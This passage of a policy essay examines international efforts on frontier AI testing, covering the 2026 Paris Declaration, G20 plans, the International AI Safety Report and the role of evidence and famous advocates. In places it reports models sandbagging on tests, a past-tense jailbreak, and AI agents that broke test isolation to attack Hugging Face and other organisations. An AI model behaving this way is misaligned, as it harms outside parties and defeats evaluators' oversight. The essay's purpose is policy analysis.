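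Someone still has to design the format and decide which findings are sensitive, which the Network has left open. Without a common rule, a company could withhold a result because it was embarrassing.

The promise on outside testing has the most qualifiers. Developers commit to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The first condition may be meant to avoid wasteful requirements, such as a full outside evaluation of a small model that translates menus. The second may be meant to accommodate agreements that a company may already have with a government institute.

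Together, though, they let the developer decide whether to allow a test, how thorough it should be and what terms apply. OpenAI could keep its arrangement with METR, including the right to approve what METR publishes, and still honour the Declaration. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter because it requires outside evaluation unless one of its exceptions applies.

Another passage seems to go further because it omits "where appropriate". The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. But a company can only comply with standards that exist, and no national authority has to create any, so the commitment may add nothing in a country where testing is voluntary.

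Developers make a firmer commitment on shutdown, promising "fail-safe mechanisms" to stop model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. If an agent broke out of its test environment during training, the developer should have a way to stop it. Covering internal use matters because a model can cause harm before any customer has access to it.

Even this provision has gaps. Restrictions and pauses count as well as full shutdowns, and the Declaration doesn't say when a company has to use any of them or require anyone to test whether the mechanism works. The phrase "within their control" also excludes copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which both signed, have released such models.

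The signatories mention a related danger, "abliteration", which means altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models, but they don't promise any particular safeguard.

The signatories commit in general terms to sharing information and giving early warning about incidents. On the details, they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments promise secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, but they recognize only that the law on liability for large-scale damage needs to be clear.

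The Paris Declaration covers comparing results more fully than the Seoul commitments do, but it has less on acting on them. It has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too risky, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that it also sets no shared limits on risk. The Seoul promise is still in effect, and the Declaration cites it with approval, but four of the nine companies in Paris were not original Seoul signatories.

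### Who signed, and who stayed away

Nine governments and nine companies signed, according to the list the Dutch ministry published on 10 November. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, as did early reports. The Canadian list lacks Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also has four civil society signatories, including SaferAI and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. Canada described the declaration as open to new endorsements, so the three missing governments may have joined later. Neither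 list includes a reason why Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian one.

The wording also differs slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list "verification" among the areas where signatories want immediate results, while the Canadian version doesn't. The difference has little practical effect because it is in the introduction, not the commitments, but it shows how informal the procedure is. A treaty has a depositary, an official who keeps the authoritative text and the list of parties, whereas a reader of the Paris Declaration has to compare government websites.

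The main absentees from the Dutch list are the United States, China, Google and Meta. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, according to Stanciuc. The United States was the only government named as a participant by the French presidency that was not on the list. By then, the United States and China were holding their own talks on AI.

Only four of the Network's ten members signed: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. The United States and Singapore, two of the main contributors to the Network's guide, did not. Both can still help develop the common framework through the Network, but they haven't promised to use it.

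Google and Meta both signed the Seoul commitments. Google also signed the EU's stricter Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign. Even if only Google were absent, the proposed repository would have a large gap for a government that wants to compare all the leading models.

The biggest practical advantage of the sign-on procedure is that companies can sign even if their government doesn't, as American companies did. A communiqué would not have allowed this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft can publish results in a common format without waiting for a US law, as long as existing law doesn't forbid it.

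### Does it matter that nobody can enforce it?

Critics of the Declaration, including the French AI safety group CeSIA, mostly object to its lack of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had "nothing against anything in the statement" but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He argued that earlier voluntary promises had not worked. The Canadian technology site BetaKit says it is unclear how effective the commitments can be without the two countries that lead in AI.

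The French presidency argues that the risks cross borders and nobody can manage them alone. ABC Color reports that it also presents the Declaration as the first to bring together commitments from AI companies to an international, coordinated response. That claim needs some qualification, since 16 companies had already made joint commitments in Seoul. In Paris, however, governments and companies signed the same text and accepted duties towards each other, such as protecting whistleblowers on one side and disclosing risks on the other.

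The critics are right about the promises that could cost a company money or delay a release. A developer that is weeks behind a competitor has a strong reason to decide that an outside evaluation isn't "appropriate" this time. The Declaration gives no one the authority to overrule that decision, and outsiders might never learn of it.

A common reporting format mainly needs coordination, so this part of the Declaration could succeed without penalties. Once several companies and institutes use the same format, others have a reason to adopt it, because customers and governments can then compare their models. Global News suggests that standardised results could be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own models. However, the signatories haven't said who will do the work.

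Governments could also turn the promises into law. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue in Ottawa or London that independent evaluation is wrong in principle after signing, though it could still cite the qualifiers. But the signatories may want different laws. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026).

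### The attempt to bring in the G20

The UK wants to take the subject to a larger group. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he sets out four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
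2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The third is the closest to an evaluation norm and, unlike the Paris text, has no qualifier yet, but it is only a sentence in a proposal. Burnham has asked UK AISI to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. That gives the institute a chance to write the first draft, as the Americans did successfully in the Network.

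The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact could cover the countries missing from Paris. But G20 leaders normally agree on communiqués by consensus, so either government could insist on removing the third guardrail or adding "where appropriate" to it. If either did, Britain could offer the stronger version as a declaration that countries could choose to sign, but the signatories would probably be much the same as in Paris.

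Another problem is that the leaders' summit isn't until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In the meantime, he has offered UK AISI's help to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations. Neither offer needs the G20's agreement.

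## How much does evidence count?

Evidence can settle an argument about how to test an AI model, but it has much less effect on whether governments agree to require the test. Negotiators draw on measurements of whether a testing method works, scientific assessments of what is known about a risk, and past incidents. In the summer of 2026, they had several serious new incidents to consider.

### Measuring the tests

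A measurement helps most when everyone already wants a common method but disagrees about a detail. For example, a delegate could cite the Network's figures on how often model judges disagreed with human reviewers to argue that a standard should require testers to check some automated grades by hand. National bodies in ISO and IEC need technical reasons to vote against a draft, so such figures are more useful to them than a general worry about reliability.

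Measurements can also count against a solution that sounds obvious. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Tidler, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 60 language model benchmarks. Half were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models from each other. A benchmark's age and number of questions mattered most for saturation, and keeping the questions secret gave no robust protection. A committee that wants a benchmark to last should therefore plan to replace the questions regularly rather than rely on hiding them.

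*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines who brings evidence to regulators in the United States, where federal agencies ask the public to comment on proposed rules. The study used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

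This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical studies, at least through public comments. Companies can still make their case in private meetings or through employees on standards committees. The count covers only what regulators received, which may differ from what persuaded them. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Its author argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

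### Why officials listen to experts

In a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts influence international agreements. He used the term "epistemic community" for a group of experts who share certain values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. When officials face a technical problem they don't understand, they can't easily work out which policy would serve their country, so they ask these experts for advice. The experts then define the problem and suggest solutions. Some take government jobs, which makes their influence last longer. One of Haas's examples was the atmospheric scientists who helped bring about limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

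Officials are uncertain about AI, but the people who test AI models only partly fit Haas's description, because they agree more about statistics than about which dangers are realistic or what governments should do.

Governments can also pick experts who already agree with them. Haas himself noted that officials sometimes seek advice to justify a policy they want for political reasons. Research cited by Tran and colleagues also suggests this, since only 5% of the scientific papers cited by US congressional committees and party-aligned think tanks were cited by both sides. If both accounts are partly right, evidence should count most before a government has decided what it wants.

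### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

In 2023, the governments at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Britain also agreed to provide the secretariat for the assessment, called the International AI Safety Report, until it has a long-term international home, according to the UK government (2025).

More than 30 people write the *International AI Safety Report*. Specialists review early drafts, and a fuller draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, to companies and civil society groups, and to an Expert Advisory Panel. The writers decide which comments to accept. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one panel member, and the company reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

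The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedure for settling disputes in the first edition. The chair first looks for consensus on the panel. If there is none, the chair decides, and members who still disagree can ask for a footnote or an appendix that records their view. Governments have much more control over the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. An official who dislikes a finding about AI can't remove it this way, but a government that never approved the wording can disown it more easily.

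The objection about handpicked experts applies most strongly to the panel. The UK government's July 2025 list, *International AI Safety Report*, names nominees from 28 countries. About half the nominees were government officials or advisers. Brazil chose a computer science professor, Japan a Sony executive, and the United States a Commerce Department lawyer. The panel only advises, so this matters less than it would if members had a vote. The chair, Bengio, has more power, and he has called for stronger safety measures.

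However, the Report's writing group includes Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, who have taken different positions on how much evidence regulation needs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They could work on one text partly because the Report makes no policy recommendations. The 2024 rules required this neutrality, which probably also made it easier for the EU and China to take part. The drawback is that a government can accept all the findings without acting on them.

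Neutrality was not enough to keep the United States involved. The country is not among those named in the 2026 edition, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to support the Report.

### What the Report says about testing, and who used it

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how a model performs in tests before release and what it does in the real world. One cause is that many benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to measure. Models can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts. In experiments, some models have also deliberately done worse when tested ("sandbagging"), and models now recognise more often that they are in a test.

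Even a sound benchmark may be a poor predictor of how a model behaves with real users. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Testers also can't anticipate every way a model might fail. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

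These findings give a negotiator good reasons to ask for monitoring and incident reports after release as well as tests before it. They also make it harder for a company to argue that a good score proves a model safe.

It is hard to show that any of this changed an adopted text. The Report's first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. The summit's statement added no testing requirement. Olson reports in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that the physicist and safety campaigner Max Tegmark complained that the statement should at least have addressed the Report's security concerns. In New Delhi a year later, companies promised better evaluations in different languages. The 2026 edition warns that safeguards can fail in languages that are rare in a model's training data, but the Network had tested for this problem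 a year earlier.

The Paris Declaration of November 2026 seems to match the Report more closely, since both concentrate on dangers such as misuse and loss of control, but this could mean only that governments kept their original priorities. They had already named misuse, control and cybersecurity in the Bletchley Declaration, before the Report's first edition existed, and the Report took its focus from that declaration. Bengio is a clearer link, because he also helped write the EU's Code of Practice.

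The Report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025 and concludes that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control. By July, officials were dealing with events it could not have covered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. METR (2026) investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was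 scoring them, rather than to steal the answers.

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents are unusually relevant to evaluation standards because they happened during evaluations. They show that agents can attack real companies and that a test can cause the harm it is meant to help prevent. A standard for testing agents would have to specify how to contain them as well as how to score them.

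| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | G7 leaders discuss AI with company heads in Evian |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its models |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their findings |
| 21 September | Leaders from more than 20 countries call for stronger human oversight of advanced AI |
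| September and October | France asks the other G7 countries to form a group on testing and incidents |
| 9 November | Governments and companies sign the Paris Declaration |

The Declaration came 116 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. That is fast for an international text, but the order of events doesn't prove that the attack caused it. G7 leaders had put AI on their agenda in June, so France might well have sought a declaration anyway.

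There is some better evidence of influence. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces a post in which the French president wrote that people had "already seen" that AI brings real risks to collective security. BetaKit also presents the hacks by rogue agents as the background to the Declaration. Macron didn't name an incident, though, and politicians often use recent events to support plans they already had.

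Another clue is the developers' promise to be able to stop their models even during training and internal use. It resembles a response to the July attack more than any other passage in the text does. A draft from before the attack that lacked this promise would be much stronger evidence that the attack influenced the text.

Other parts of the Declaration fit this explanation less well. If the attack had driven the negotiations, we might expect firm rules on reporting incidents. Macron listed better sharing of alerts among his three priorities, but the signatories committed to it only in general terms.

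The American response is the clearest example of an incident failing to change a government's position. In February 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Mint's *US totally rejects global AI governance* reports that he criticised a focus on "speculative risks" and warned about control by bureaucracies. After July, an attack by AI agents was hard to call speculative. But *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that in late September President Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

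French digital minister Anne Le Hénanff held two meetings that autumn to seek support for the G7 group. The United States would not join a statement with the other six countries and asked to wait for the results of its own assessment. An unnamed White House official called the proposal vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026).

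The United States doesn't oppose testing itself. The *five-step roadmap* notes that Trump signed an order in June setting up a voluntary framework for the government to test frontier models. The attack may have weakened the American argument that the risks were speculative, but it didn't address the objection to international bodies. More evidence of danger is unlikely to persuade a government mainly concerned with who will be in charge.

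### Should governments wait for more evidence?

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that a rule could have prevented.

Some politicians, investors and researchers want evidence before governments regulate AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appealed to science and empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should change the existing rules only once they understand AI's "marginal risk", meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. This test is fair, because restricting a chatbot may achieve very little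 if a criminal can already find the same instructions with a search engine. Bommasani and 16 co-authors take a more limited position, asking for strong evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what they can measure. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A good record can mislead too, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded. Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. They add that the Bommasani article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies.

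The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can abuse the demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong in any particular case. An author's business interests are a reason to check an argument, but they don't refute it. The point about disclosure is strong, though, because if companies hold most of the evidence, a government that waits for it may wait a very long time.

Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to produce evidence. They set out 15 goals for such policies and argue that the EU, the United States, China and four other countries could all do more. A duty to report incidents needs less justification than a ban on a model, because one purpose of the reports is to find out whether stronger rules are needed. The duty is also easier to repeal if the danger turns out to be small. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to evaluate their riskiest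 models, and a California law, SB 53, covers safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to judge what these rules have achieved.

Such duties still cost money, and a firm that has to produce evidence about itself has an interest in the result. Tidler and colleagues summarise a *Science* article by experts from the EU's AI Office and other institutions that suggests a way to limit the burden. A regulator would first check that an evaluation suits its purpose and is necessary, then weigh its cost against its effectiveness. Regulators would also need some agreement on methods, because otherwise a legal duty to report test results could give them figures as hard to compare as METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol.

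The incidents of 2026 have changed this debate more for hacking than for other dangers. AI agents have now attacked a real company, so nobody can reasonably ask for a first example. For biological weapons, the evidence is still indirect. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice make such weapons. They did this without proof of harm, and people who want to wait for evidence are reluctant to require that by law.

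### What seismologists did for the nuclear test ban

Experts have sometimes prepared a testing method long before governments were ready to use it. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check whether a suspicious tremor was an earthquake or a secret nuclear test, so their 1963 treaty left out underground explosions.

In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. The group designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic records, agreed on common formats, and tested the system in large exercises in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. Its task was to make the system work, while governments reserved the decision about whether it would be good enough to police a ban.

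When full negotiations on a test-ban treaty began in 1994, governments had a monitoring design that scientists from rival countries had already tried, and the treaty's monitoring system built on it. But the end of the Cold War did much more than seismology to make the negotiations possible, and by then the experts had been working for well over a decade. Good measurements also could not win over every government. India blocked consensus in Geneva in 1996, so supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. It has still not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

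Government AI institutes can copy much of what the seismologists did. They can run joint exercises, agree on formats and find faults before any treaty depends on the results. A narrow technical task can also keep rivals working together while their governments disagree about policy. If an agreement becomes politically possible, negotiators will already have a method ready.

Reliable evidence is harder to get about AI models than about earthquakes or explosions. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas recording an earthquake doesn't change it. Seismic stations can pick up an explosion from another country, but an evaluator usually needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. The seismologists also knew what they were looking for, while governments haven't agreed on which AI abilities would be unacceptable, let alone on a score that would prove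 a model has them.

The other problem is that AI changes quickly. The physics of an underground explosion stayed the same for the 20 years the experts needed. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that in a single year, the length of coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour. AI institutes would have to keep revising their tests while they waited for governments to agree.

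## What difference do spokespeople make?

A well-known supporter can get a proposal noticed, but there is much less evidence that fame gets a demanding rule adopted. Campaigns for AI testing rely heavily on famous supporters. Nobel laureates sign open letters, heads of AI companies speak at the G7, and presidents launch appeals. The people who write the clauses are mostly unknown to the public, but they may matter more than the famous supporters do.

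### An accidental experiment

The effect of a famous name is hard to measure because famous people may also write better proposals. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) avoided this problem in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organisation that writes internet standards.

Anyone can send the IETF a draft, and an email then announces its title and authors. Between 2000 and 2003 the IETF received so many drafts that its clerical staff often replaced some of the names in these emails with "et al.", regardless of who the authors were, especially in the rush before a meeting. The front page of each draft still listed every name.

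Simcoe and Waguespack treated authors as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group. They studied 3,719 drafts that people had submitted on their own initiative, including 127 where the email left out a chair's name. Their simplest model gives these chances that the IETF would eventually publish a draft:

| Authors | All names in the email | Names missing from the email |
|---|---|---|
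| Include a working group chair | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Don't include a chair | 5.5% | 0.4% |

Drafts with missing names did 5.1 percentage points worse even when no chair was involved, probably because authors had hurried to finish them before a meeting or readers had less time for them. For drafts by chairs the drop was 11.7 points, which leaves 6.6 points as the effect of hiding a chair's name, or about two-thirds of the 10.1-point advantage chairs had when the email named them. *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the version published in 2011, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

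The chairs' names seem to have helped by drawing attention to the drafts. The IETF received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, so few people could have read them all. The average draft came up on 1.4 of the IETF's mailing lists. Having a chair among the authors raised that by about 0.7, but most of this gain disappeared if the email announcing the draft hid the chair's name. Drafts by named chairs also went through more revisions, which may have made them better.

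Simcoe and Waguespack then checked whether chairs got an unfair advantage. If the IETF had published weak drafts because of who wrote them, other people should have cited those documents less often. Later IETF documents cited the chairs' work more, while patent citations showed no clear difference and the results for academic articles were mixed. They tentatively concluded that an author's name was a useful clue to quality, though citations inside the IETF may themselves reflect respect for the author.

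The effect is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. When Simcoe and Waguespack added authors' past publications to the model, hiding a chair's name made almost no difference, but hiding the names of authors with long publication records still mattered. Readers may therefore have been responding to experience rather than rank.

For drafts that working groups had taken on, the estimated effect of a chair's name was almost exactly zero. But only about 54 of these drafts had a hidden chair, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −16 to +16 percentage points. The study therefore can't rule out an effect as large as the one for individual drafts.

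The distinction matters because only working group drafts can become formal IETF standards. An individual draft can be published as a useful document, or a working group may occasionally adopt it. So the clearest evidence that high-status names help comes from the stage before anyone has agreed to write a standard. An AI testing method would be at a similar stage before a national body proposed it to SC 42. The high-status authors in this study were also experienced engineers, so we can't assume that a Nobel laureate or a chief executive would have the same effect.

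### How a norm spreads

Changing what governments expect of AI developers takes more than attention. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe a norm "life cycle" in which advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a group of states. Once enough states have adopted the norm, others follow. Eventually people stop arguing about it and take it for granted.

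The table applies this model to AI testing and compares it with what we would expect if everyone simply followed their own interests.

| Stage | What the life cycle predicts | What interests alone would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Governments accept a duty to test after advocates persuade them, sometimes at a cost to themselves | Governments accept it when it helps their companies or security, whether or not anyone campaigns |
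| Cascade | Many more join quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want to belong and be respected | Each joins when its own costs and benefits change |
| Internalisation | Developers test out of habit and professional training | Developers stop testing when it becomes too expensive |

Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is votes for women. Campaigners took more than 80 years, from 1848 to 1930, to win women the vote in 20 countries, all of which faced strong pressure at home. About 48 more countries followed in the next 20 years, including some with no such pressure. The ban on anti-personnel landmines spread much faster. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by December.

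Both norms took off after about a third of the world's states had accepted them, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens earlier. They admit they can't explain why the turning point comes when it does. The turning point is easier to identify afterwards than to predict, so the one-third figure is at best a rough guide.

A third of the UN's members is about 64 countries. The New Delhi declaration on AI was endorsed by 86, but it didn't require anyone to test a model. It matters which countries join, too. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. Britain and France were critical to the landmine ban because they made landmines. Similarly, the United States and China are critical to a norm on frontier AI testing because they make frontier models.

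The landmine ban spread without the United States, so the absence of one critical state doesn't always stop a norm. Advocates can also go directly to companies, as environmental campaigners did over McDonald's sandwich containers. This approach may suit AI testing, because a few companies develop most of the leading models and can let outsiders test them without waiting for a treaty.

Governments might adopt a reporting format because it is practical to use the same one as many other countries, so a rapid increase in signatures would not prove that they had come to believe in testing. How people behave when they break the norm is better evidence. The United States felt it had to explain why it still needed landmines in South Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as evidence that it recognised the norm against them. If a company released a powerful model without outside tests and felt no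 need to give a reason, that would suggest there was no norm yet. If companies kept allowing tests after a competitor had stopped, that would be stronger evidence of a norm than their giving reasons for skipping them.

### What the scientists asked for

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, had more than 200 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, according to *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025). Former heads of state and more than 70 organisations also supported it. According to the call's press release, the French AI safety group CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley organised it.

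They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", meaning things that AI systems must never do or be used for. Their examples included letting AI launch nuclear weapons and releasing hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. However, CoinGeek reports that the campaign did not endorse any particular red line.

This probably made it easier to collect signatures. A lawyer worried about mass surveillance and a biologist worried about engineered viruses could sign the same letter without agreeing on priorities. But it also left governments without a finished clause to accept or reject. A rule against helping people make biological weapons, for example, would need a test, a score that counts as a violation, and someone to check the result. The campaign suggested that scientists could publish verifiable standards later.

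By the end of November 2026, a month before the deadline, neither the New Delhi declaration nor the Paris Declaration had set a shared red line. A treaty in 15 months would have been unusually fast, so missing the deadline wouldn't prove the campaign had no influence. The campaign may have made it easier for politicians to talk about limits on AI. Still, the result fits the objection that famous spokespeople draw attention to an issue without changing what agreements say.

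Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* is even more sceptical, comparing the long series of such appeals to "experts screaming into the void". Former presidents and prime ministers have since joined Nobel laureates and AI leaders in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, which asks governments to manage AI more urgently. *More than 1200 AI experts call for framework to manage pace* reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, researchers also petitioned for a way to control the pace of development. Each new letter may help keep the subject in the news, but a minister who has already read several would probably learn little from another list of eminent names.

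### A call from heads of government

The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" had more powerful supporters. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

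The leaders made three main requests:

1. Companies should test advanced models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. These tests should be mandatory.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN members should consider creating an institution to set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds.

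The appeal was much closer to an evaluation norm than the Red Lines letter was, but it didn't set the thresholds or create the institution. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a global agreement would take years and let companies carry on until then. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says the EU and the United States should instead enforce the laws they already have, with heavy fines or prison sentences for executives. He is right that governments shouldn't use negotiations as an excuse to neglect existing law. But enforcement after an attack doesn't give governments a common way to test a model beforehand, so they could reasonably enforce their laws and negotiate at the same time.

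Seven weeks later, the Paris Declaration cited the Call by name. This is better evidence of influence than there is for the Red Lines campaign, and Stubb supported both texts. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that he also welcomed business leaders' presence in the remote discussion.

But the Paris text is weaker than what the 22 leaders demanded. It has no general duty to test every frontier model before deployment, and it doesn't mention a new UN institution. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". One likely reason is that the leaders were mostly asking others to act, since few of their countries have a frontier developer. The Paris signatories included the companies that would have to open their models.

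A head of government's support for one text doesn't always carry over to the next, either. Canada, Finland and Norway backed both the September Call and the Paris Declaration. Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa backed the Call but are not on the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of Paris signatories. France and Britain stayed out of the Call but later signed the Declaration. A president can quickly put a subject on the agenda, but other governments still decide which texts to sign.

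### When company heads make the case

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies embed outside evaluators. OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. The proposal was narrower than the leaders' appeal, but companies could act on it without waiting for a government.

Evaluators who work inside a company could see problems that tests of a finished model would miss. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, not after a public release. But evaluators who rely on a company for daily access may hesitate to criticise it. The value of the arrangement would depend on what they could see, who paid them, and whether they could publish without permission.

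Only two developers had committed to embedded evaluators, and the Paris Declaration doesn't mention the idea. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both took part in the meeting, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, and both their companies signed the Declaration. Even two of the most influential people in the industry either could not get their own promise into the joint text or did not insist on it.

People often object that such spokespeople speak for their employers, and there is some reason for suspicion. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Amodei called for American leadership on AI. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* points out that, only five days earlier, the Trump administration had used export controls to make Anthropic take down its newest models. Anthropic said those restrictions were not warranted. A person can want international rules and still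 oppose a particular restriction, but listeners should know that the company's business was at stake.

OpenAI's pledge also fits more than one motive. If only Anthropic let evaluators in, it alone would bear the cost and risk bad publicity. Once OpenAI agreed to do the same, Anthropic was at less of a disadvantage to its main competitor. Both companies may sincerely think outside checks are necessary, but we can't tell that from a promise that also serves their interests.

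The Red Lines letter is evidence against the simplest version of the objection. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Google DeepMind's Ian Goodfellow and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, all signed it. Amodei and Altman did not, though Jackson notes that both had supported an earlier statement on the risks of AI. Jackson thinks the difference was that the new letter called for binding rules. People who work for an AI company can therefore ask for more than its CEO will support.

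Company heads also know things that outside scientists don't. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* reports that Anthropic based its warnings about AI systems that train their successors on internal evidence. That makes the warnings important, but outsiders can't easily check them. A chief executive would be more convincing if independent researchers could see the same evidence, or if the company supported a rule that it would have to follow even when competitors ignored theirs.

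Scientists can have interests too. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, may benefit if governments take the risks more seriously. But their jobs don't make either Bengio or Amodei wrong.

### The people who control the text

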